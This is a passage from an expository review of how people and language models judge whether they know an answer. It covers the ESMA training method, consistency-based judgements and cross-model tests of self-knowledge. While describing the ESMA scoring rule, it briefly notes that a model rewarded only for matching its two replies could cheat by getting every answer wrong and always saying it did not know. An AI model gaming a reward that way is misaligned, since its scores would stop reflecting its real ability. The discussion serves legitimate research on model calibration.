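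A tester without access to a model's training can recombine real questions, much as Reder and Ritter recombined arithmetic problems. If the model knows where one politician was born and which school another attended, the tester can ask which school the first attended and where the second was born. The names and the types of question are familiar, but the model may not know the answers. The tester then compares the false-alarm rate for these questions with the rate for similar questions about little-known politicians. A higher rate for the familiar names would suggest that familiarity is driving the judgement.

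She could also copy the priming experiments by having the model rate some of a question's words for pleasantness earlier in the same context. That is a weaker imitation, because people had to remember the words they had rated, while the model can still read them. The model might also treat the earlier mention as a hint about the answer. Having the model rate unrelated words instead would provide a control.

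In all these tests, familiar names may also lead to more candidate answers, as they may have done in Brown and Bradley's study. The tester should sample several answers to each question before and after the added exposure. If the model gives the same wrong answer more consistently after the exposure, its higher judgement could come from that answer instead of the familiar name.

### Internal signals for known names

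Researchers have found signals inside language models that could cause this error. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) identified patterns in a model's internal state that distinguish names it recognises from names it does not. Strengthening the "known" pattern made the model invent details about people and things it had never encountered, and strengthening the "unknown" pattern made it decline questions it could answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a signal for declining to answer is active by default and signals for a known name suppress it. This can produce a wrong answer when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write.

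### Training a model to report what it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to judge their own knowledge and then tried to rule out cue familiarity. Each model answered a trivia question in one context and, in a separate context, answered yes or no when asked whether it knew the answer.

Their training method, called ESMA, uses an evolution strategy, which improves a model by trying out random changes to its weights.

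1. Make many copies of the model and add different random noise to the weights of each.
2. Have every copy answer the trivia questions and the matching questions about its own knowledge.
3. Score each pair of replies. A right answer with "yes" earns 2 points, a right answer with "no" earns 1, a wrong answer with "no" earns 1, and a wrong answer with "yes" earns nothing.
4. Change the original model's weights by an average of the random changes, in which changes that scored above average count in favour and those that scored below average count against.
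5. Repeat with the new model.

The points for right answers prevent a form of cheating. If only the match between the two replies counted, a model could earn full marks by getting every question wrong and always saying it did not know.

Park and colleagues applied this method to five small open models, using English trivia questions. The table shows the results before and after training. The shares of "yes" replies are calculated from the accuracy, "yes" rates and error rates they published.

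| Model | Right answers | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% → 42% | 58% → 58% | 50% → 23% | 0.20 → 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% → 51% | 23% → 71% | 15% → 31% | 0.29 → 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% → 61% | 48% → 81% | 24% → 47% | 0.64 → 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47% → 56% | 20% → 69% | 19% → 33% | 0.04 → 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% → 56% | 17% → 73% | 12% → 39% | 0.20 → 0.89 |

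Discrimination improved in all five models after training. The smallest model stopped saying "yes" to many questions it got wrong. The other four said "yes" far more often when they were right, but also more often when they were wrong, so their untrained versions would be better for someone who wanted fewer false claims of knowledge.

Three larger commercial models, which the researchers did not train, had d′ scores of 0.95 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), 0.94 (GPT 5.2) and 0.68 (Gemini 3 Flash). Gemini had the highest share of judgements that matched its results, at 91%, because it was usually right and its judgement was nearly always "yes". Its judgement was also "yes" for 88% of the questions it got wrong.

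Several further tests suggest that the trained models had learned more than how to reply to one prompt:

- The researchers also scored the Qwen models by the probability of "yes" instead of the reply itself. After training, all three had an AUROC of about 0.75. The 3B model had started at 0.601.
- In another test, a single prompt asked the trivia question and allowed "I don't know" as a reply. The training had never used this prompt. The share of questions on which the choice to answer matched the model's knowledge rose from 52% to 65% in the 1.5B model, from 60% to 78% in the 3B model and from 60% to 67% in the 7B model.
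- The improvement carried over to other question sets and to languages other than English without further training.

When the researchers applied only the largest 10% of the weight changes to the 1.5B model, its d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.75, which was most of the gain. They suggest that a specialised part of the network might support self-knowledge, but the result doesn't show that one exists, because a few large changes could also make the model rely more heavily on familiarity.

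### Whether invented facts remove familiarity

To rule out familiarity, Park and colleagues used FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of the questions, with their answers, without asking it to judge whether it knew the answers. They then applied ESMA using ordinary trivia.

| Version of the model | Right answers | Judgement agrees with result | d′ |
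|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.45% | 76.18% | 0.23 |
| After learning the invented facts | 51.64% | 53.92% | 0.20 |
| After ESMA as well | 51.09% | 48.97% | 0.65 |

Park and colleagues conclude from the rise in d′ from 0.20 to 0.65 that the model consults its internal states and does not depend on cue familiarity. The other figures make the rise itself doubtful. Agreement fell to almost exactly the 48.91% that a model with the same accuracy would have scored by always saying "no". If all the figures in the last row come from the same replies, they are consistent only if the model said "yes" to about one question in a thousand, compared with about half before ESMA. A d′ calculated from so few "yes" replies could change greatly if one or two of them changed. AUROC, calculated from the probability of "yes", would be more informative here.

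Even a reliable rise would not rule out familiarity as the explanation. Invented events are unfamiliar at first, but training on questions about them makes those questions familiar. The model was trained on half of the questions and then got about half right, which suggests that it mostly answered the ones it had seen correctly and failed the others. If so, it could separate its right answers from its wrong ones just by recognising which questions had appeared in training. ESMA could have taught it to do this, because a model is also more likely to answer familiar trivia questions correctly.

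The low d′ before ESMA is consistent with this explanation. It shows only that the model's yes-or-no replies did not yet distinguish the questions it had learned from the others. ESMA might have connected those replies to knowledge of the answer or to familiarity with the question, and either change would raise d′.

A better version of the test would make the unlearned questions as familiar as the learned ones. The tester could train the model on the wording of every question but supply the answers to only half, as Schunn and colleagues repeatedly showed people problems without letting them answer. She could also add passages that mention the same invented people and events without giving the missing facts, and reword every question for the test. If the model still output "yes" more often for the questions whose answers it had learned, familiarity with the names and wording could not explain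 the difference.

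## Testing whether the judgement rests on what comes to mind

The priming experiments suggest that a familiar question can raise a person's feeling of knowing before she searches her memory for the answer. Once she starts searching, a first letter, a related name or part of an old lesson may come to mind, as happens when a word is on the tip of the tongue. In *How Do We Know That We Know?*, Koriat (1993) proposed the accessibility model, in which people judge whether they know an answer by how much of this material comes to mind and how easily it does.

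### From fragments to a judgement

The model describes a feeling of knowing as a by-product of the search for the answer.

1. The question sets off a search, which brings up fragments such as letters, associations, facts about the topic and other possible answers.
2. Some fragments belong to the right answer and others do not. The person has no direct way to tell which are which.
3. She judges from the total amount of material and from how quickly, vividly or persistently it comes to mind. If a lot comes quickly, she feels that she knows the answer. If nothing comes, she feels that she doesn't.
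4. A stronger feeling encourages her to go on searching.

Koriat's explanation for why such a judgement can be accurate is that most of what people retrieve is right. Suppose something comes to a woman's mind for 30 of 100 questions, and it is right for 27 of them. She knows few of the answers, but she can safely treat something coming to mind as a sign of knowledge, because it is right 90% of the time. A man who thinks of something for 80 of the questions and is right on 30 knows slightly more than she does, but the same rule would mislead him on 50 questions. The accuracy of the judgement therefore depends on the share of retrieved answers that are right (output-bound accuracy), rather than on the share of all questions that a person can answer.

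Wrong fragments of an answer can be used to test between the two accounts. A monitor of the kind Hart proposed would detect only the right answer, so wrong fragments should not raise the judgement. Under the accessibility model, wrong fragments should raise it too. Earlier experiments could not settle this. In one by Blake, people tried to recall three letters, and they more often expected to recognise the full set when they recalled more letters correctly. But Blake made them report three letters every time, even if they had to guess, and counted only the right ones, so the result did not show how people could know which of their letters were right.

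### Counting right and wrong letters

In Koriat's first experiment, 30 students memorised strings of four consonants, such as TLBN. Each string appeared for one second, and the students then named the colours of printed words for about 18 seconds. Then they reported as many letters as they could remember. One wrong letter cancelled all their points for that string, so they had a reason not to guess. Finally, they rated their chance of recognising the string from 0 to 100 and tried to pick it from eight options.

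| Letters reported | Average rating | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

To see the effect of wrong letters, Koriat compared strings for which students had reported the same number of right letters. Reporting more wrong letters went with a higher rating in 19 of 20 comparisons and with poorer recognition in 15 of 19. The control is needed because someone who reports many wrong letters usually reports few right ones, so in the raw data the average rating falls from 68 with no wrong letters to 39 with three. Twice, a student reported the whole string from the previous trial. All four letters were wrong, and the average rating was 90.

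The ratings still predicted recognition fairly well, with an average gamma of 0.55, because 89% of the reported letters were right. Koriat and Levy-Sadot note that the number of letters a student reported predicted recognition on its own, with a gamma of 0.58. An observer who counted those letters, without knowing which were right, could have predicted the student's recognition about as well as she did.

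Right letters did raise ratings somewhat more than wrong ones. When students reported four letters, their ratings averaged 88.6 if all four were right and 82.0 if some were wrong. This could be a sign of direct access, but a second experiment suggests another explanation. Koriat timed 24 students as they recalled strings of five letters, and found that they began sooner when their reports were more accurate. Among reports with the same number of letters, they gave higher ratings to those they began sooner (43.1 against 38.8). The students could therefore have used speed as a cue to accuracy, although the experiment doesn't rule out that direct access also contributed.

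The third experiment replaced letters with a vaguer kind of knowledge. Twenty-four students learned the Hebrew meanings of 48 invented words. When they couldn't recall a meaning, they could say whether it was good or bad, or abstain. Their ratings averaged 50 when they classified the meaning correctly, 47 when they classified it wrongly and 35 when they abstained. Having an impression of the meaning raised the rating almost as much when the impression was wrong as when it was right. In this experiment, however, the ratings barely predicted recognition. Students recognised 61% of the meanings they had rated higher and 57% of those they had rated lower. The results therefore support the model's account of where the judgement comes from, but they cannot test its explanation of accuracy.

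### Questions that mislead

A student who has just written down four letters may feel obliged to give a high rating. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) avoided this problem by using some people's answers to predict the judgements of others who gave no answer.

Thirty-six students tried 95 general-knowledge questions. Each question's accessibility was the share of students who gave any answer, and its output-bound accuracy was the share of those answers that were right. Only six students answered when asked for Bob Dylan's original surname, but all six correctly said Zimmerman, so that question scored 17% for accessibility and 100% for accuracy. Fourteen answered when asked for the first Roman emperor, but none said Augustus, so that question scored 39% and 0%.

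Students also rated their chance of recognising each answer among four options. Across all the questions, gamma between rating and recognition was 0.49, which would normally be taken as evidence of good monitoring. But it was 0.69 for the 52 questions that drew mostly right answers and −0.05 for the 37 that drew mostly wrong ones. Counting only questions that a student had left blank, the figures were 0.50 and −0.05. On the 37 misleading questions, the higher half of the ratings averaged 94%, but students picked the right option 31% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

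In a second experiment, Koriat gave 30 other students five seconds to rate each question and told them not to search deliberately for the answer. The recognition test now had two options. He matched the misleading questions with straightforward ones that had drawn about as many answers, and added a set that drew very few. The table leaves out the questions that students answered immediately.

| Answers the questions usually draw | Average rating | Answers recognised | Gamma |
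|---|---|---|---|
| Many, mostly right | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.31 |
| Many, mostly wrong | 76.4% | 43.9% | −0.18 |
| Few | 58.7% | 45.1% | 0.02 |

Students gave the same ratings to the straightforward and the misleading questions, although they knew far more answers to the straightforward ones. They recognised the right answer about as often for the misleading questions as for questions that drew few answers, yet rated the misleading ones much higher. Among the misleading questions, a higher rating went with a lower chance of choosing the right answer.

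The negative correlation partly reflects how hard the test was. For the misleading questions, the wrong option was usually the most common wrong answer from the first experiment, so students who had thought of a wrong answer often saw it among the options. A less tempting option might have moved the correlation closer to zero. The ratings don't have this problem, because students gave them before they saw the options.

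The method assumes that when a question draws answers from some people, it also brings fragments to mind for those who can't answer it. To check this, a third experiment gave 18 students 30 seconds per question to write down any clues they had. When they couldn't answer, they wrote an average of 0.38 clues per question for both the straightforward and the misleading questions, compared with 0.17 for questions that draw few answers. The assumption holds, but most failures produced no written clue at all, and even in those cases students gave higher ratings to questions that usually draw many answers. Koriat takes this to mean that people have clues they can't put into words, but those questions might also have been more familiar.

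### Confidence in the most popular answer

A lot can come to mind about a question without all of it supporting the same answer. Koriat compared misleading questions that had drawn up to three different wrong answers with those that had drawn four or more. Quick ratings averaged 77.5% for the first group and 78.4% for the second, so people did not seem to lower their ratings when the possible answers conflicted. This evidence is indirect, because the different answers came from different people.

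Agreement among impressions matters more once a person has to choose an answer and rate her confidence in it. In Koriat's later self-consistency account, she considers a small sample of impressions, each favouring one answer. She chooses the answer that most of them favour, and her confidence depends on how strongly they agree. People with similar backgrounds draw on similar impressions, so the most popular answer also tends to attract the most confidence, whether or not it is right.

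Suppose, for example, that 70% of the impressions people have about Australia's capital favour Sydney and 30% favour Canberra, and that each person draws five at random and chooses the city most of them favour. About 84% of people will choose Sydney, and on average 77% of the impressions they drew will agree with that choice. The rest will correctly choose Canberra, but on average only 64% of the impressions they drew will agree with it. If confidence follows agreement, the people who are wrong will be more confident than those who are right.

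In a 1976 experiment that Koriat describes, English speakers guessed the translations of words from unrelated languages and rated their confidence. Higher confidence was linked to right choices when most people chose the right translation, but to wrong choices when most people chose a wrong one.

### Separating accessibility from familiarity

The question "In which U.S. state is Yale University located?" misleads Israeli students. In the group that Koriat and Levy-Sadot describe, 42% gave an answer, naming nine different states but never Connecticut. Students who gave no answer also had an unduly strong feeling of knowing, perhaps because they had often heard of Yale or because the names of several states came to mind.

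Koriat and Levy-Sadot separated familiarity from accessibility by choosing general-knowledge questions in which the two varied independently. In their account, familiarity acts first because it determines whether a person bothers to search her memory. If the question is unfamiliar, she hardly searches, so the number of answers a search could have produced has little effect on her judgement.

The results fitted this account. Both cues raised feelings of knowing, but accessibility did so mostly when familiarity was high. When the experimenters varied the timing, this pattern appeared in delayed judgements but not in immediate ones. The timing of accessibility's effect is not entirely settled, since the five-second ratings in the 1995 study already depended on how many answers a question usually draws. Koriat and Levy-Sadot concluded that accessibility may work in two ways.

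A tester can use the same design with a language model, but she needs a different way to measure accessibility, because counting blanks won't work for a model that almost always answers. One substitute is output consistency, or how concentrated the model's answers to a question are across samples or options. This measure is closer to the agreement in the self-consistency account than to the amount of material in the 1993 model, so a result for one may not apply to the other.

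| Name in the question | Model's sampled answers | If only familiarity counts | If only consistency counts | If consistency counts once the name is familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Nearly all the same | High | High | High |
| Familiar | Scattered | High | Low | Medium |
| Unfamiliar | Nearly all the same | Low | High | Low |
| Unfamiliar | Scattered | Low | Low | Low |

The third row needs questions that a model answers consistently without knowing the subject. For example, if asked for the nationality of an obscure person with an Italian-sounding name, the model may answer "Italian" every time. Accuracy should be about the same in each row, or the tester can't tell whether the judgement depends on the cue or on knowledge. The tester can also vary the timing by asking for the judgement in a fresh context and again after the model has tried to answer.

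### Ten models that learned to predict their accuracy

On multiple-choice questions, a tester can calculate a model's output consistency exactly from the probability it assigns to each option. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, used this to find out what models learn when researchers train them to judge their own knowledge. They took ten small open models and questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the right option. Its output consistency was

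consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. To calculate H, one multiplies each option's probability by its logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if a single option has all the probability.

The researchers added a small set of trainable weights to each model, and an output that produced a number between 0 and 1. They trained these to predict the model's accuracy on each question before it answered. They held back whole topics, such as ophthalmology, for the test. Before training, the percentages the models stated had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on the test topics was 0.73.

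On most topics, the predictions matched consistency better than accuracy, which is a reason to doubt that they show self-knowledge. For Qwen3.5-9B, predictions on medical questions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, but on arithmetic they correlated at 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Across the ten models, the correlation with consistency was higher by 0.12 on average for the academic and medical questions, and the correlation with accuracy was higher by 0.27 for arithmetic.

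Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic models were tested on easy multiplication after training on easy addition, easy subtraction and harder multiplication. The ophthalmology questions were further from their training questions, which came from other branches of medicine. The arithmetic-trained models' predictions also followed consistency when the researchers tested them on academic and medical questions. Across individual questions, predictions followed accuracy less and consistency more as the distance from the training questions grew.

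The order of learning fits this explanation. On the academic and medical questions, predictions followed consistency early in training. Later, the models in effect learned their scores on the training questions, so their predictions matched accuracy almost perfectly on those questions but not on new topics.

The predictions may have followed consistency because it is easy to read from the model's last layer, where the answer is almost complete. To test this, the researchers repeated the training with the extra output attached halfway through the network. The predictions were less accurate overall but still followed consistency. The advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared.

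### One wrong answer, given consistently

Consistency and accuracy usually go together, because a model that has learned the right answer gives it consistently. The exception is when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. The table shows three invented questions with four options each.

| Question | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Each of the other two | Accuracy | Consistency |
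|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| The model is consistently wrong | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| The model has no idea | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

If a model's judgement follows consistency, it is 0.79 both for the question whose answer the model knows and for the one it reliably gets wrong. The judgement is 0 for the question on which the model guesses, even though the model is far more likely to get that question right than the one it consistently gets wrong.

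The score for such a judgement depends on the test set. Suppose a tester uses 100 questions that the model knows and 100 on which it guesses, and the model draws its answers according to the probabilities in the table. The AUROC of the judgement will be about 0.86. If she replaces the known questions with 100 that the model consistently gets wrong, the AUROC will fall to about 0.25, well below chance, even though the judgement works in the same way. Koriat's students showed the same kind of reversal, with a positive correlation on straightforward questions and a negative one on misleading ones.

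Yax and colleagues found this error in real models. Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25% on the four-option medical questions, although its accuracy on many of them was close to zero. To predict less than 25%, the model would need evidence against its own preferred answer, and with such evidence it could have chosen a different option. The researchers therefore suggest that a model may be unable to detect its most consistent errors on its own. They point to a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, in which people's confidence in visual judgements followed their chance of repeating the same answer more closely than their chance of being right. The two studies define consistency differently, so their similar results are not evidence of a common mechanism.

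A test set should therefore include enough questions to which the model consistently gives wrong answers. The tester can find these questions by sampling many answers to each one. Before using them, she should check the answer key by hand, because when a capable model gives the same "wrong" answer every time, the key may be wrong.

### Judgements when every answer is wrong

The example suggests a simple experiment in which accuracy stays at zero while consistency varies. Fu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B after training it to judge whether it could answer a question. They sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 questions for which all 16 were wrong. J is the share of probability that the model gave to "yes" rather than "no".

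| Share of samples giving the most common wrong answer | Questions | Average J |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 840 | 0.41 |
| 20–40% | 178 | 0.49 |
| 40–60% | 71 | 0.57 |
| 60–80% | 29 | 0.59 |
| 80–100% | 31 | 0.81 |

Knowledge can't explain the rise in J, because the model got none of these questions right in any sample. However, the relationship is weak, with a rank correlation of 0.24, and the highest average comes from only 31 questions.

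The researchers also placed short texts before 1,460 questions in the model's input, leaving out any text that contained the right answer.

| Text before the question | Average J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 43.6% |
| Related sentences, correct | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 0.77 | 39.7% |

Incorrect sentences about the subject raised the judgement more than correct ones did, while accuracy fell slightly. This resembles the effect of wrong letters in the 1993 experiment. But a related sentence also makes the topic more familiar, so the test can't separate accessibility from familiarity. Unrelated sentences halved J without making the model any less accurate, so the judgement also reacts to text that has nothing to do with the question.

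Fu and colleagues did not run the same tests on the model before its training, so they cannot say whether the training created this sensitivity or the model already had it.

### Judgements as the reasoning accumulates

A model's written reasoning brings up more material as it goes on, as a person's memory search does. Fu and colleagues had the model write solutions to 440 mathematics problems. They then showed it progressively longer parts of each solution and asked each time whether it could solve the problem.

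| Part of the solution shown | AUROC | Average J for right solutions minus average J for wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| First 25% | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| First 50% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| First 75% | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| All | 0.91 | 0.32 |

The judgement separated right solutions from wrong ones better as more of the reasoning became available. The largest improvement came with the complete solution, but that normally includes the answer, so the last figure reflects confidence rather than a feeling of knowing. The figures for up to 75% of the reasoning are better evidence about the feeling of knowing, and they show a smaller improvement.

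A model's judgement can also become more certain without becoming more accurate. In a preliminary experiment, Fu and colleagues found that J moved towards 0 or 1 as reasoning accumulated. The AUROC they reported there measured how well an early J predicted the model's own final "yes" or "no", so a model could score well while being wrong about its solutions. A tester should always check the judgement against whether the solution is right.

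### After a model learns new facts

A judgement based on cues stays accurate only while the cues keep their usual connection with right answers. Teaching a model new facts can change that connection, which may be why this training made the judgement less accurate in six of the seven models Fu and colleagues tested. The judgement's accuracy hardly changed in the seventh, Qwen2.5-14B.

In their main experiment, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B ordinary training on 5,000 trivia questions. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 68% to 87%, but its accuracy on 1,000 other questions fell from 67% to 55%. On those other questions, the AUROC of its yes-or-no judgement fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Agreement among sampled answers did little better, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.57 depending on how they measured agreement. It therefore can't reliably replace the judgement after such training.

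Under the accessibility model, the decline could occur because training on answers makes answers of every kind come more readily, including wrong ones, so the language model would overestimate what it knows. Results from the seven language models only partly support this explanation. After learning new facts, four wrongly judged "yes" more often on questions they couldn't answer, and three did so less often. Fu and colleagues cite Koriat's theory as their motivation, but they state that their training neither reproduces nor validates the human process. Their results support the narrower conclusion that the judgement depends on the model's current state and the text it is given, and can rise when accuracy does not.

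The remedy was to retrain the judgement whenever the model learned new facts. Fu and colleagues taught a model three successive batches of facts. When they trained the judgement only after the first batch, its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and the share of wrong answers it approved (the false-alarm rate) rose from 46% to 75%. When they retrained it after every batch, AUROC stayed at 0.80 and the false-alarm rate fell to 20%. A tester who looked only at AUROC would have missed most of the damage, so checks after an update should also include the false-alarm rate.

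## Checking whether the judgement is about the answerer or about the question

More people can name the capital of France than the capital of Burkina Faso. Someone who says she is more likely to know the French one will usually be right, even if she considers only how many people know each answer. In that case, she is judging the questions rather than her own memory. Judgements based on what comes to mind can have the same limitation, because similar things come to mind for most people.

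Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. Both get 40 right, and both get another 40 wrong. Of the remaining 20, A alone gets ten right and B alone gets the other ten right. Asked whether it can answer each question, A says "yes" to the 40 that both get right, "no" to the 40 that both get wrong, and "yes" to five in each group of ten. Its judgements predict its own results with an AUROC of 0.90, but they predict B's results equally well. On the 20 questions where the models differ, the judgements are no better than chance at predicting either model's results. A high AUROC therefore doesn't rule out the possibility, which Kadavath and colleagues raised about P(IK), that the model has learned only which questions are hard.

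### A student's judgement and other people's results

Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, tested this in people, using data from 168 students, most of whom had taken part in the 1984 experiments on recognition, relearning and perceptual identification. Each student used her feeling of knowing to rank the general-knowledge questions she had missed, then took a criterion test on them. The researchers compared her ranking with two others, based on published data from other people. One ranked the questions by normative difficulty, the share of people who had recalled each answer, and the other by the average feeling of knowing among people who had failed to recall it.

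| Ranking used to predict a student's results | Gamma | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Normative difficulty | 0.38 | 69% |
| Her own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 64% |
| Other people's average feeling of knowing | 0.12 | 56% |

A stranger with a table showing how hard each question is for people in general could therefore predict a student's results better than the student could. In Nelson and colleagues' study, this advantage was significant for both recognition tests, but there was none for relearning.

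Random error in the students' judgements doesn't explain the result. When students compared the same two questions again, nearly all the choices they changed involved questions with tied or adjacent ranks. Even when the questions were further apart, difficulty still predicted recognition better than their judgements did. Students' feelings of knowing also correlated more strongly with other people's (0.41) than with their own later performance (0.28).

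But the students did have some information about themselves. Among questions of similar difficulty, a student's own judgement predicted her recognition with a gamma of 0.34, while the small remaining differences in difficulty had almost no predictive value (0.08). A student might know, for example, that she once took a geography course, which an average across many people would not reflect.

Nelson and colleagues call this privileged access, meaning only that other people don't happen to have the information, without claiming that nobody else could have it. Remembering a geography course would count, so the result is compatible with inference as well as direct access. The evidence of privileged access is what the judgement still predicts when the question's difficulty is held constant.

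### Measuring what the model's own judgement adds

A tester can apply the same idea to language models in five steps.

1. Have several models answer every question. In separate contexts, ask each model whether it can answer, and don't let it reason in writing first.
2. Choose one model to predict. For each question, calculate how many of the others answered correctly and how many said they could.
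3. Use those two figures to predict the chosen model's results. Fit the prediction on half the questions and test it on the rest.
4. Add the chosen model's own judgement and measure how much the prediction improves.
5. Replace its judgement with one from a model that did not contribute to the figures, and measure the improvement again.

If both judgements improve the prediction equally, they probably contain the same information about the question. If the model's own judgement helps more, it contains information specific to that model. The tester should also report the results separately for questions on which the models disagree, since including the questions on which they agree can hide a difference.

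### Twenty models and a shared scale of difficulty

In the largest study of this problem, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks. Before each attempt, they asked the model to judge, yes or no, whether it could answer without extra help, such as a Wikipedia passage or a list of options. On five benchmarks, they also asked models that had succeeded with the help whether they could have succeeded without it. The judgements made before and after the attempt had a similar structure.

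Some models say "yes" much more readily than others. To allow for this, Moran and Whiting used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each model gives every question a hidden score and says "yes" when the score passes that model's threshold. If one model says "yes" to 80 questions and another says "yes" to only 50 of those 80, their hidden scores can still be perfectly correlated even though 30 replies differ.

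They then calculated how much of the variation in these scores a single scale could explain, and compared each question's position on that scale with its position on a similar scale for the models' results. The last column below includes only questions that between 10% and 90% of models answered correctly and that between 10% and 90% said they could answer.

| Benchmark | Variation explained by the first scale | By the second scale | Correlation with results, all questions | Correlation with results, disputed questions |
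|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (SQuAD) | 55% | 29% | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 48% | 17% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Contracts (LegalBench) | 36% | 31% | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 25% | 12% | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH) | 36% | 21% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 37% | 18% | 0.28 | 0.15 |

On general knowledge and academic subjects, the models largely share one scale of difficulty and differ mainly in their thresholds. The evidence for a single scale is weaker on contracts, where a second scale explains almost as much as the first. However, Moran and Whiting argue that models with very high or low rates of "yes" can create a spurious second scale. They treat the mathematics and programming figures as exploratory because the data do not fit the assumptions behind the correlation. The last two columns show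 that the shared judgement follows difficulty mostly on questions that nearly all models get right or nearly all get wrong.

Their most direct test compares models in pairs. If A says it can answer a question and B says it can't, does A in fact do better? Write C for a model's confidence and R for its result. Across questions, the covariance (how far two quantities rise and fall together) is

cov(C_A − C_B, R_A − R_B) = cov(C_A, R_A) + cov(C_B, R_B) − cov(C_A, R_B) − cov(C_B, R_A).

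The two positive terms measure how well each model's confidence predicts its own results, and the two negative terms measure how well it predicts the other model's results. If each model's confidence predicts both models' results equally well, the total is zero.

Moran and Whiting measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Tau averaged 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. They also shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each judgement with its result, which removes the negative terms and leaves the positive ones. Tau was then clearly higher on every benchmark except competition mathematics, so most of what made the models' judgements accurate applied equally to other models.

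The small remaining relationship vanished among models of similar accuracy. A stronger model that says "yes" more often can produce a positive tau even if its judgements carry no information about particular questions. A model's estimate of its overall ability is separate from its judgement about a particular question.

Moran and Whiting also sampled one model's judgement 20 times per question and compared how often it said "yes" with the average judgement of all the models. The table gives the AUROC for predicting that model's results.

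| Benchmark | Model | Own judgement | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Contracts | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

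The average judgement was better in six of the seven rows. In the 1986 study, by contrast, students predicted their own results better than other people's average feeling of knowing did. The comparison isn't exact, because the students judged only questions they had missed, which removes many of the easiest ones. The students' judgements also improved predictions based on question difficulty, but the table can't show how much a model's own judgement would improve predictions based on the average.

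A model whose yes-or-no judgements are weak may still have the information. On three benchmarks, a simple program that counted features of the question and of the model's written reasoning, such as hedging words and length, predicted success better than the model's own judgement. On contracts, the program's AUROC was 0.79 and the judgement's was 0.47. Yes-or-no replies also can't show how two models differ when both say "yes". The study is therefore strong evidence against using such replies to choose which model should answer a question, but weaker evidence that models have no information about themselves.

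### Why mathematics looked like an exception

Average tau was higher on competition mathematics, at 0.072, and tau exceeded 0.3 for several pairs. The effect also persisted among models of similar accuracy, as it should if the models knew their own strengths.

Moran and Whiting then separated reasoning models from the rest. Median tau was 0.129 when a reasoning model was paired with a non-reasoning one, but pairs of the same type showed no significant relationship. The difference arose because reasoning models, when asked only whether they could solve a problem, often solved it in their replies and then judged the attempt. Moran and Whiting identified these cases with a program that looked for at least three of five signs, including mathematical notation, numbered steps and a reply longer than 120 words.

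A judgement made after trying the problem is confidence in an answer rather than a feeling of knowing. In mixed pairs, often one model had tried the problem and the other had not, so their judgements were based on different evidence.

This explanation doesn't account for the missing signal in pairs of two reasoning models. The two can fail on different problems, and if each has just tried a problem, its confidence should still help predict its own success. Perhaps both are confident in nearly all their attempts, right or wrong. The missing signal therefore doesn't prove that solving the problem caused the signal in the mixed pairs. A tester could check this by limiting the judgement to a single token, which leaves no room for written work, and seeing whether the advantage disappears.

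### Games that reward using one's own certainty

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests models without asking for their confidence. In its Delegate Game, a model first sees 50 questions and whether a teammate answered each correctly. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

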